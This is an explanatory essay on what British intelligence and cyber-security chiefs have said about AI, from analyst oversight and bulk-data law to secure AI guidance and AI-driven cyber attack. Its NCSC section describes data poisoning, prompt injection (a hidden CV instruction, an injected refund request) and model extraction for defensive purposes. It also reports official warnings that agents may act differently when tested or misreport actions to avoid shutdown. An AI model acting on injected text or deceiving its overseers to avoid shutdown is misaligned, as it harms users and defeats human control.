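# What the heads of GCHQ, MI5, MI6 and the NCSC have said about AI risk and security

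## AI as a tool under human judgement: the agencies, Jeremy Fleming and Richard Moore

### The agencies and their heads

Britain has three intelligence agencies. GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications and data. MI5, formally the Security Service, counters terrorism, espionage and other state threats inside the United Kingdom. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), gathers secret intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, advises the public and businesses and helps defend the country against cyber attack. Its chief executive answers to GCHQ's director.

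| Body | Head | In post |
|---|---|---|
| GCHQ | Jeremy Fleming | April 2017 to May 2023 |
| GCHQ | Anne Keast-Butler | from May 2023 |
| MI5 | Ken McCallum | from April 2020 |
| MI6 | Richard Moore | October 2020 to September 2025 |
| MI6 | Blaise Metreweli | from October 2025 |
| NCSC | Lindy Cameron | October 2020 to early 2024 |
| NCSC | Felicity Oswald (interim) | early 2024 to October 2024 |
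| NCSC | Richard Horne | from October 2024 |

The heads of these bodies now speak in public fairly often. *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, welcomed this as a clear break from the past. Anyone can compare what they say about AI systems' abilities with public tests, but almost nobody can check what they say about operations, because the evidence is secret. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who audits the use of surveillance powers, see more than the public does but publish only part of it. The agencies also want the speeches to bring them recruits, partners and public trust.

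### Fleming's case for AI at GCHQ

Fleming's fullest statement on the subject is GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI that the agency published in February 2021 with a foreword by him. The paper's case for AI begins with the growth of the world's data, which GCHQ reckoned was almost doubling every two years. Two months later, in the *Director's 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture* at Imperial College London, Fleming put that year's total at 74 zettabytes (74 trillion gigabytes), up from two in 2010, which is a doubling about every 25 months. How much of this data GCHQ collects is secret, but no agency can hire analysts at that rate. GCHQ therefore needs AI, which it defined as software that learns to find patterns in data.

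The agency gave four examples of what such software could do.

- Against cyber attack, it could watch networks for strange website requests or suspicious emails, add each new pattern to a "dictionary" of known ones, and help to trace malicious software to its origin.
- Against trafficking, it could map the people, accounts and payments behind a smuggling group, and combine images, messages and sensor data to predict where an illegal cargo will go.
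- Against child sexual abuse, it could spot grooming in chat rooms, follow one offender across several disguised accounts, and sort seized images so that analysts have to look at fewer of them. GCHQ cited 2.88 million accounts on the most harmful dark web sites in 2020.
- Against foreign disinformation, it could check claims against trusted sources, detect faked video and audio, and find the networks of hijacked computers that run false social media accounts.

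All four are prospects. GCHQ gave no error rates and described no case in which AI had already changed the outcome.

GCHQ also wrote that AI does well on narrow problems with plenty of data and clear feedback, but badly on broad or ambiguous problems and wherever the past is a poor guide to the future. It added that opponents can fool AI, and that AI misses things people take for granted, such as psychology and emotion. Its main rule for work on individuals was therefore that software may gather material and suggest where to look, but a human analyst decides what the material means. GCHQ called this "augmented intelligence", a model that RUSI had recommended in a review that GCHQ had funded.

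Some of that reasoning has dated. In 2021 GCHQ wrote that AI handled only tightly defined problems and that machines with general intelligence were still science fiction. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now handle broad, loosely specified work, and agentic AI uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. The software's limits are therefore becoming a weaker reason to keep an analyst in charge. GCHQ's other reason doesn't depend on how good the software is. The agency's decisions can affect someone's privacy or the country's security, so it has to be able to explain them and answer for them.

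An invented trafficking case shows how the rule should work in practice. The steps follow GCHQ's description of its procedures. In this case, investigators know of one bank account that a smuggling group uses.

1. An analyst records why the search is necessary and proportionate. "Necessary" means that it serves one of GCHQ's legal purposes, here the prevention of serious crime, and that there is no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. "Proportionate" means that the likely value justifies the intrusion and that the search interferes with privacy as little as possible. If GCHQ needs to intercept new communications, a Secretary of State must authorise a warrant and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve it.
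2. The software follows payments in and out of the account, connects them with other accounts, messages and shipments, and ranks the people who look most like members of the group.
3. The analyst sees the ranking together with its margin of error.
4. The analyst compares the top names with other evidence. A regular payment could be a smuggler's fee or money for a relative. The analyst decides which, and the software triggers no action by itself.
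5. GCHQ passes its conclusions to the National Crime Agency, which runs the investigation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office can later audit the reasons that the analyst wrote down in step 1.

Step 4 matters because most of the people the software flags can be innocent. Suppose it scans a million account holders, of whom 100 are traffickers, and that it catches 90% of the traffickers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will then flag 90 traffickers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a trafficker, so an agency that acted on the list automatically would mostly act against the innocent. Human review has weaknesses too. Ten thousand names are a lot to check, tired analysts may start to trust the ranking, and the ten traffickers the software missed never reach an analyst.

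GCHQ accepted that cyber defence often has to run at machine speed, without a human making every decision. A firewall would be useless if someone had to approve each block. This exception has become more important with GCHQ's later plans for agentic cyber defence.

GCHQ's ethical commitments follow from the same concern with individuals. It distinguished bias in training data, in designers' choices and in results, and promised to examine its models' outputs for all three. It also argued that a team drawn from one social group is less likely to notice discrimination. It admitted that the most powerful methods are often those whose reasoning nobody can fully reconstruct, so it planned to test systems for reliability, show users the uncertainty in each result, and treat any AI conclusion about a person as one piece of evidence among several. Each system would also have a maintenance plan, because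 software trained on old data gets worse as the world changes. Much of this was still to come in 2021, when GCHQ was developing its code of practice and reviewing its internal governance, so the paper is better evidence of what the agency intended than of what it did.

### Technology, China and the Cabinet

Outside that paper, Fleming said relatively little about AI. His Imperial lecture is known for its warning of a "moment of reckoning" over the control of key technologies in general, and he mentioned AI only in passing. Imperial College London's *GCHQ Director*, the university's account of the lecture, quotes his fear that the West would not shape the technologies on which it would depend. Fleming was mainly worried about technical standards, because a government that writes them can build its own values into everyone's equipment. His example was a "smart city" system that tracks residents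 when tracking traffic would be enough.

He proposed sorting technologies into tiers. Britain should keep full control of a very few, such as parts of its cryptography. For a broader group, it should encourage several suppliers, preferably in friendly countries. For everything else, it should use its buying power to get safe products. He didn't say which tier AI belonged in. It is hard to place because the agencies would like a sovereign supply, but private companies mostly pay for it, as GCHQ had acknowledged.

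In his annual security lecture at RUSI, *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?*, Fleming (2022) developed the argument about standards. He accused the Chinese Communist Party of using technology to control markets, client states and its own citizens. His examples were a proposed redesign of the internet's basic rules, a centralised digital currency and the BeiDou satellite navigation system. He also urged Britain to watch quantum computing and advanced chips, but made no separate case about AI. The lecture took place seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and suggests that AI was then far from the top of the agencies' public agenda.

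In April 2023 Fleming, who left GCHQ the following month, briefed the Cabinet on AI with Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser. The Jersey Evening Post reported that Downing Street gave few details of the briefing and named only one risk, disinformation. When journalists asked about a threat to humanity's existence, the Prime Minister's spokesman said the government was well aware of the potential risks from artificial general intelligence, which GCHQ had described as science fiction two years earlier. It is not known whether Fleming had raised the subject. The government had also just launched an AI task force, which grew into the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

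### Privacy and the rules on bulk data

The main objection to Fleming's programme concerns privacy, and GCHQ set out several versions of it. Some researchers feared a "chilling effect", in which people behave differently because software may be analysing them. Others feared that several systems, each acceptable alone, might together reveal far more than any one of them. Some argued instead that AI reduces intrusion, because analysts read less personal material when software sifts it first. GCHQ replied that staff must assess necessity and proportionality twice, before using operational data to train a system and again before applying the system to operational data, and that outside inspectors can audit the assessments. The agency also quoted the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, who in 2018 had ranked Britain's privacy laws among the most rigorous in the world.

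The two sides disagree about when an intrusion happens. AI helps if it happens when a person reads a message, but not if it happens when the state takes a copy, and in that case AI may increase the intrusion by making huge collections worth keeping. In May 2021, in a case brought by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and others, the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception engages the right to privacy from the first stage, and that the interference deepens as the agency moves towards examining a particular person's data. The ruling partly supported both sides. The court also found that Britain's older interception regime, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had replaced, lacked adequate safeguards.

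Procedures protect people only if staff follow them. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years because it had not followed the rules on storing and deleting it. The case concerned data handling in general, not AI, but AI systems need this kind of large, long-lived data store.

Meanwhile the agencies were asking for looser rules on bulk personal datasets, which are collections of records about many people, most of whom are of no interest to an intelligence agency. Under the 2016 Act, an agency needed a warrant approved by a Judicial Commissioner to keep and examine such a dataset, even if anyone could download the same data. The agencies argued that this was too burdensome for material that is hardly private. One of their reasons was that a company could freely train AI on text and images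 for which they had to seek a warrant. David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords who reviewed the Act in 2023, recommended a lighter regime.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 introduced a class of datasets in which people have low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A Judicial Commissioner approves categories of such data in advance, and an agency head, or an official acting for them, can then authorise each dataset within a category without going back to the commissioner. More sensitive datasets still need a warrant, which now lasts twelve months instead of six.

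Civil liberties groups objected that the new class was vague and might include things like photographs people had posted on social media. A stronger criticism, which comes from GCHQ's own list of worries, is that the legal test depends on how private a dataset is, while the value of AI lies largely in combining datasets. A news archive, a company register and a set of public photographs may each be harmless, but a system trained on or searching all of them may still reveal where somebody lives, works and worships. Proportionality assessments can catch this when the data is used, but the lighter test applied when it is collected is less likely to.

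### Moore's case for the human agent

GCHQ works mainly with data, so Fleming's question was how people should supervise software. MI6 faced the more basic question of whether it would still be needed. Alex Younger, Moore's predecessor, had already raised it in a 2018 speech published by MI6, calling the data age a potentially existential challenge to an intelligence agency's traditional methods.

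In his first public speech as chief, at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London in November 2021, Moore warned that Britain's adversaries were "pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology because mastery would give them leverage, according to DW's *UK spy chief* (2021). MI6 could not match the world's technology industry on its own, so it had to work with outside firms and tell them something about its problems. *Human Intelligence in the Digital Age*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, adds that MI6 officers have to operate undetected despite worldwide surveillance.

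Moore (2023), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, answered the question about MI6's future before an audience in Prague. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI will make open information vastly easier to find and use. It will also fill the world with convincing fakes.
2. What everybody can find gives nobody an advantage. Secrets that AI cannot reach, and reports that someone has verified, therefore become more valuable.
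3. Human agents can get such secrets, and they do more than collect. MI6 can direct them to a subject, they can point out questions that nobody in London had thought to ask, and sometimes they can influence a decision inside a government or terrorist group.
4. Agents take these risks because they trust another person, and that kind of relationship will stay human however far AI advances.

Moore said his teams were using AI to augment their own judgement of how people might act, and were combining it with bulk data to identify and disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia for use in Ukraine. He gave no figures, and outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed. He also expected MI6 to be asked more often for intelligence on hostile states' reckless uses of AI.

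In September 2024 Moore and William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote in a joint Financial Times article that their agencies were using generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and pick out important items from masses of data. They said they were also training AI to simulate attacks on their own operations, to find out whether an opponent could detect those operations.

In his farewell speech in Istanbul, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, Moore (2025) mentioned AI only briefly and returned to recruiting and running agents as MI6's work. He also launched Silent Courier, a dark web portal through which anyone in the world can offer MI6 information. The portal illustrates the division of labour he had in mind, in which people make contact through technology and an officer then takes over.

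### Which parts depend on the limits of AI

The first two steps are mostly economics, and they are convincing. If an AI system can find something in seconds, knowing it is no advantage over a rival with a similar system. But Moore's word "secrets" covers different things. Some are facts that leave traces, such as a factory's output or troop movements. As AI improves, it may work these out from satellite images, shipping records and prices, so they will tend to become open information. Other secrets exist only in a few people's heads, such as what a president has decided to do next month, and the premium on these should last.

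It also doesn't follow that human agents will deliver the secrets. A hidden document can come from a person who copies it or from someone who breaks into the computer that holds it. If AI makes breaking in easier, secrets may become more valuable while the work of getting them moves from MI6 to GCHQ. Moore partly allowed for this when he spoke in Prague of reporting from both human agents and technical operations. His argument is a good one for secret intelligence, but it is weaker as a case for MI6's use of human agents to get it.

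The third step has held up only partly. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that only people could ask a question nobody had thought of, but it is much less reasonable now that AI systems can propose hundreds of lines of enquiry. A well-placed agent still has the advantage of access. Someone in a meeting can notice who fell silent and who wasn't invited, and a model can't analyse those details if nobody recorded them. An agent's influence also depends on access, and will last as long as people make the decisions in private.

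Moore defined human intelligence in the age of AI as the things that machines cannot do, and immediately added that machines would advance "with startling speed". His definition covers less as they advance. He also granted that digital tools might come to predict human behaviour better than people can, which would remove most of the reason for reserving judgement about people to MI6's officers.

Moore made no such concession about trust. He told the story of an agent codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who deceived German intelligence in Lisbon in 1944. MI6 officers helped look after her until she died, just past 100. Someone thinking of betraying a dictatorship wants a similar promise of protection, perhaps escape, and support for life, and more capable software does not remove that need. But the British state makes and keeps the promise, and the claim that an agent must also confide in a human officer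 is a guess about what people will want. Plenty of people already tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Moore's "always" is stronger than his evidence, although agents whose lives are at stake will probably want a human officer for some time yet.

Moore argued that demand for human agents will rise, but said much less about supply. The BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief*, a report on his 2021 speech, noted that biometric data and facial recognition had made it far harder for officers to enter hostile countries under false identities. Better AI makes this worse, because it can connect a face at an airport with an old photograph or a pattern of phone use. Each agent may become more valuable while MI6 can safely run fewer of them. Fakes make a verified report more valuable, but they also make it harder to verify a document that an agent hands over.

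Like Moore, his successor Blaise Metreweli promised to use AI to "augment, not replace" human skills (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, 2025). A year later, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), she urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions so that AI does not outgrow people's ability to control it.

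## Building AI systems that resist attack: Lindy Cameron at the NCSC

Lindy Cameron, head of the NCSC until early 2024, was concerned with what happens when someone attacks the AI system itself, whereas Fleming and Moore were mainly concerned with how their own staff should use AI. Such attacks matter to GCHQ's analysts too, because an analyst who reviews a model's suggestions can catch some of its mistakes but will struggle if an opponent has trained the model to omit certain names.

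### The lesson of the early internet

Cameron set out her case in June 2023 at Chatham House, an international affairs think tank in London (Cameron, 2023, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*). She compared the excitement about large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) with the internet boom of the 1990s. People then expected the internet to be benign and gave little thought to security. Criminals and hostile states still exploit some weaknesses that date from its beginning.

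Cameron concluded that developers have to build security into AI from the start, because nobody can count on adding it later, and that vendors should do more of the work instead of leaving individual users to carry the risk. This is the "secure by design" approach, which Britain and its Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also recommend for ordinary software.

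Cameron gave few reasons for either conclusion, but others are easy to infer. Once thousands of products depend on a piece of software, changing its foundations breaks them, so its maker tends to patch around a flaw instead of removing it. Flaws in an AI model are also harder to find and correct than a faulty line of code, because the model stores what it has learned across billions of numbers. As Cameron pointed out, even the creators of LLMs don't fully know what happens inside them.

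The argument for making vendors responsible for security is partly that customers often lack the knowledge they would need. A small firm that buys a chatbot, for example, can't inspect its training data. It would also be wasteful for 10,000 customers to each work around the same flaw, and many would do it badly. Customers still have some work that nobody else can do for them, such as stopping staff from pasting confidential documents into a chatbot, which was one of Cameron's examples.

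### How attacks on AI differ

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, and attackers look for mistakes in them. A machine-learning system gets its rules from data, so anyone who controls some of the data can influence the rules. This makes data poisoning possible. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, defines it as introducing malicious data into a training set to compromise the system's performance or behaviour.

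Suppose an email service trains its spam filter on users' reports. A spammer who opens thousands of accounts and marks his own messages as "not spam" can train the filter to let them through, even if its code has no faults. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

Prompt injection works on a finished model. An LLM receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, so if an attacker hides an instruction in the material, the model may follow it. The NCSC's example is a recruitment system that scores CVs. Without any access to the recruiter's computers, a candidate can add hidden text to a CV instructing the system to approve it for interview, and the system may do so.

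Databases have long had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent it by marking which part of a request is the command and which is data. David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this doesn't work for LLMs because they have no separate channels for commands and data. An LLM predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

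Attackers can also send a model many questions and use the answers to copy its abilities or recover parts of its training data. The security company NCC Group was already finding weaknesses like these in practice when Cameron was at the NCSC. In its *News Reaction* (2023), chief scientist Chris Anley listed data poisoning, leaks of sensitive training data and the bypassing of safeguards among the problems.

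### The 2023 guidelines

Five months after the speech, on 27 November 2023, the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. According to the NCSC's announcement, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The countries included the whole G7, Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. China did not endorse them, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety a few weeks earlier. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors, which probably made the advice more practical but may also have made it milder.

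The guidelines are voluntary, and no one inspects developers or punishes those who ignore them. Firms don't have to report what they do, so it is hard to know how many follow the guidelines. The NCSC wrote mainly for companies that build products on top of a model, whether they host it themselves or reach it through another company's service. It divided the advice into four stages, which would apply, for example, to an online shop that builds an assistant on a large AI company's model to answer customers' questions, look up their orders and issue refunds.

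1. Design. Developers should check that AI suits the task, work out who might attack the system and how, weigh security when choosing a model, and restrict what the system can do. The shop decides that the assistant may see only the orders of the customer who has logged in. It may refund up to £50, and a member of staff has to approve anything larger.
2. Development. Developers should vet their suppliers, protect and document their data, models and prompts, and keep track of shortcuts that they will have to put right later. The shop wants to tune the assistant on old customer chats. It records where they came from, removes card numbers, looks for planted answers and keeps a clean copy of everything in case it has to start again.
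3. Deployment. Developers should protect the computers that run the system, plan for incidents, test security before release and make the safest settings the default. The shop hires testers to pose as dishonest customers. One hides an instruction in a complaint and gets a refund for an order that never existed. Before launch, the shop therefore changes its refund software to check every order against its own records, whatever the assistant requests.
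4. Operation and maintenance. Developers should monitor what goes into the system and how it behaves, test updates as they would a new version, and share what they learn. Six months after launch, refunds of just under £50 triple within a week. The logs show hundreds of similar messages, so the shop suspends refunds and warns its supplier. When the AI company updates its model, the shop repeats its tests, because the new version may fall for tricks that the old one resisted.

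The shop does most of the work of securing the system here, which is not quite what Cameron had in mind. Although it is the vendor to its own customers, it is itself a customer of the AI company and can't inspect the model's training data or repair the model. The NCSC saw this problem and said that suppliers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain, and should at least tell them about any risk the suppliers can't remove. Whether suppliers will do so depends on what they gain from it.

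### Voluntary advice and vendors' incentives

A vendor pays for security work, while its customers bear much of the cost of a breach. Suppose £1 million of extra work would prevent breaches that would cost customers £5 million and the vendor £200,000. The vendor would make more money by skipping the work. Customers could in principle pay more for a safer product, but few can tell whether a vendor's security claims are true. Advice doesn't change these incentives. The agencies argued in the guidelines that early investment avoids costly redesigns, but that will persuade only vendors who expect to need a redesign.

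The NCSC largely agrees with the objection. A few months after Cameron left, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued that companies know how to build secure technology but the market gives them no incentive to do it, according to the NCSC press release *National Cyber Security Centre CTO*. In a later blog post, he and a colleague criticised the lack of regulatory pressure on vendors, as SC Magazine UK's *UK Cyber Experts Warn of Weak Market Incentives* reported. The think tank RUSI blamed the government in a 2025 commentary, *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, which credited Britain with early leadership on secure by design in 2018 but judged that it had since lost momentum on failures in the technology market.

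The government first responded by making the advice more precise. Its code of practice, published in January 2025, builds on the NCSC's guidelines and has 13 principles. It adds a fifth stage, the safe disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life. It also divides responsibilities between those who develop a system, those who deploy it and those who control its data. Under the code, a developer who can't resolve a threat has to tell the firm deploying the system, which has to tell its users. The government worded such provisions as requirements, using "shall", but the code is voluntary.

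ETSI then took up the code and, in its first version in April 2025, turned the 13 principles into 72 provisions that firms can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a full European standard, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Cameron's successor, Richard Horne, presented the standard as a global benchmark at the NCSC's conference in April 2026, according to techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there’s no excuse*.

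A standard helps with part of the incentive problem because buyers who can't judge security themselves can require it in contracts. ETSI also has a companion document on assessing whether a system meets its standard. But firms can ignore the standard unless a contract or law requires it, and it doesn't make vendors pay when something goes wrong.

Cameron said that vendors should carry more of the burden, and liability for cyber breaches would most directly make them do so. More than three years later, the government has only promised, in its October 2026 budget, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, described this as the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question. Ministers have not said whether they want to let victims sue, place legal duties on vendors, or both.

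### A flaw with no known fix

Better incentives alone would not eliminate prompt injection, because no vendor knows how to do it. On 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted its standard, the NCSC published a warning by David C that developers may never be able to eliminate it the way they can eliminate SQL injection. They can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but models still have no boundary between instructions and data.

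Reducing an attack's chance of success gives less protection than it seems to when the attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 500 has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker may do even better by learning from failed attempts.

David C therefore recommended that developers treat an LLM as a "confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers. Ordinary software should then limit what the assistant can do, like the imaginary shop's £50 limit, which holds however thoroughly a message fools the model. He also passed on two software developers' rule that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to that person's level. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

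His account also complicates Cameron's comparison with the internet. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. The industry was able to add security later, though only after a decade of breaches, because a fix existed. No one has a fix for prompt injection, so the case for designing in security early is stronger than Cameron's comparison suggests. The lack of a fix also changes what "secure by design" can mean, because developers can't promise a model that resists every attack but can build a system in which a fooled model does little damage.

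Limiting an AI system's powers has a drawback that Cameron didn't discuss. Much of the appeal of agentic AI is that it reads outside material and acts on it without waiting for a person, and limits take away some of that. The NCSC and its Five Eyes partners nevertheless recommended strict limits in May 2026. In guidance published by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, they warned that agents inherit the weakness to prompt injection and advised organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, which resembles the shop example, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on to a customer-support agent, exploits permissions that nobody has rechecked, and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

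In its own summary, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC said more bluntly that an agent isn't ready for use if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain it. In August the NCSC added that organisations should not rely only on a model's built-in safeguards (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

Many organisations may not accept such limits. The agencies noted in the May guidance that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, which are not low-risk settings. They also described dangers that don't require an attacker, such as agents that behave differently when tested or misreport their actions to avoid being shut down. In 2023 Cameron worried that "dystopian hype" would distract people from the practical work of securing AI, but three years later the NCSC was treating some of those fears as part of that work.

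## AI in cyber attack and defence: Anne Keast-Butler and Richard Horne

Cameron spoke mainly about protecting AI systems. Anne Keast-Butler, Fleming's successor at GCHQ, and Richard Horne, the present head of the NCSC, have worried more about attackers using AI against everything else that runs on software. Both say that AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than people can, so defenders must adopt it faster than attackers do and remove old weaknesses before attackers' AI finds them.

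### From flaw to break-in

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read other people's files or take over the machine. A typical flaw goes through four steps.

1. Someone finds it. A skilled researcher might spend weeks reading code or feeding a program strange inputs. AI agents can work through far more code, in many programs at once.
2. Someone writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. First attempts often fail, but an AI agent can run each one, read the error and quickly try again.
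3. The software's maker issues a patch, an update that corrects the mistake. AI helps to write and test it. But attackers can compare the new version with the old one to see where the flaw was, and AI speeds that up too.
4. Users install the patch. AI has helped least here. A hospital has to check that the update won't break its scanners, and find a time when it can switch them off. Some of its older machines may get no patches at all because the maker no longer supports them.

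If an attacker finds the flaw before the maker does, there is no patch to install, and users can only limit the damage. But the NCSC has found that even state-linked hackers often use flaws that their victims could already have patched, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Slow patching matters more as AI improves. Suppose criminals need 30 days to turn a new patch into an exploit, and a hospital takes 45 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 15 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the hospital cuts its own to 30, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, almost twice as long, even though it patches faster. To keep its exposure to 15 days, it would have to install the patch within 16 days.

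The number of patches is also rising. Horne said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received patches for more than a thousand in a month. These patches make software safer once users install them, but until then they give attackers more clues about its flaws.

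### Keast-Butler from 2024 to 2026

*CYBERUK 2024*, Keast-Butler's (2024) speech to the NCSC's annual conference, was mostly about ransomware, Russia and China. She also said that generative AI was advancing exponentially and outpacing even its developers' expectations. She said GCHQ aimed to help build safety and security into AI, understand how adversaries would use it, and improve the agency's own work with it. Her examples of misuse were mostly existing crimes that AI made easier or worse, such as fraudsters' emails, ransomware and child abuse images.

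Two years later, AI was much more prominent in her first annual lecture at Bletchley Park, GCHQ's wartime home. In the full text, which ThePrint published in *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), she described technology and data as "no longer just tools" but transformational forces. Fleming had presented AI as a tool under an analyst's control. She also said that frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society relies on every day. This was AI that finds weaknesses in software, whereas in 2024 she had talked about AI that helps fraudsters deceive people.

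Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China*, highlighted Keast-Butler's demand that people make cyber security ten times more urgent. Nobody can measure that, and it is best understood as a message to company boards about priorities. Her more modest, practical requests were for individuals to replace passwords with passkeys, and for businesses to build security into new technology and protect their supply chains. Passkeys are login keys stored on a device, and a fake website can't trick someone into typing one.

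Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force" that brings opportunity and risk, and said that as it gains autonomy, everyone has an "intergenerational duty" to harness and secure it. She gave no argument that AI is unstoppable. How fast AI develops depends partly on what governments and companies decide, and she didn't discuss whether they should limit its development. Her advice doesn't depend on AI being unstoppable, because businesses should prepare for AI-assisted attacks even if there is only a fair chance that AI keeps improving.

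### Horne's warnings

Horne began by warning in December 2024 that the gap between the threats Britain faced and its defences was widening, and that people were widely underestimating the danger, according to NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024). The warning wasn't mainly about AI, and his evidence included a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, and another attack that had crippled the British Library.

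By April 2026 AI was central to his case. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* covered his speech to that year's CYBERUK conference, in which the storm combined rapid, AI-driven technological change with international tension. In June he gave RUSI's annual security lecture. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises his argument that organisations should treat cyber security as a contest with capable opponents and not just as a risk to manage. Unlike fires, hackers study the defences against them, so an organisation that doesn't keep improving its defences gets less safe.

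In November, launching the NCSC's annual review, Horne said Britain faced "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", in which organisations put off upgrades and kept running systems their makers no longer supported. Discoveries of new flaws had surged but, as Martin noted, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

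### The NCSC's forecasts and the AI Security Institute's tests

In January 2024 the NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat over the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by helping attackers do reconnaissance, deceive people and sort through stolen data. It thought more sophisticated uses would mostly be limited to well-resourced groups and were unlikely before 2025.

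In May 2025 the NCSC published another assessment, covering the period to 2027. It said the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The NCSC also expected a divide between organisations that kept up with AI-assisted attacks and a larger number that didn't. But it thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because skilled hackers would still have to take part.

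The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that this last forecast was too cautious about what AI could do. The institute built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. In results published in March 2026, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same computing budget. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger budget, averaged 22 steps and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts.

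A test like this is easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. In the March results, the best model averaged fewer than two of seven steps against a simulated industrial control system. A model did carry out a whole intrusion without a person guiding each step, months before the period when the NCSC thought that might become likely, but the tests don't prove that the NCSC was wrong about advanced attacks in the real world.

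The NCSC's warnings have since become stronger. In July 2026 it wrote that attackers would soon be able to launch attacks that were autonomous from beginning to end (reported in Muncaster's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (2026)). In December Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the latest progress a major step change in AI's offensive ability (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)).

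According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency thinks it highly likely in its newest forecasts that by 2028 someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90%. The ransomware forecast will be hard to score, because "AI-powered" could mean malware that makes its own decisions inside a network or just malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, which would not be a very bold prediction.

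### What the incident figures measure

Horne's best-known figure is four "nationally significant" incidents a week, a label the NCSC uses for incidents in its most serious categories. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that he repeated the figure at CYBERUK in April 2026 and said that the rate had held fairly steady since October and that most of the incidents now came from hostile states rather than criminals.

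| Year to 31 August | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 3.9 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 1.5 |

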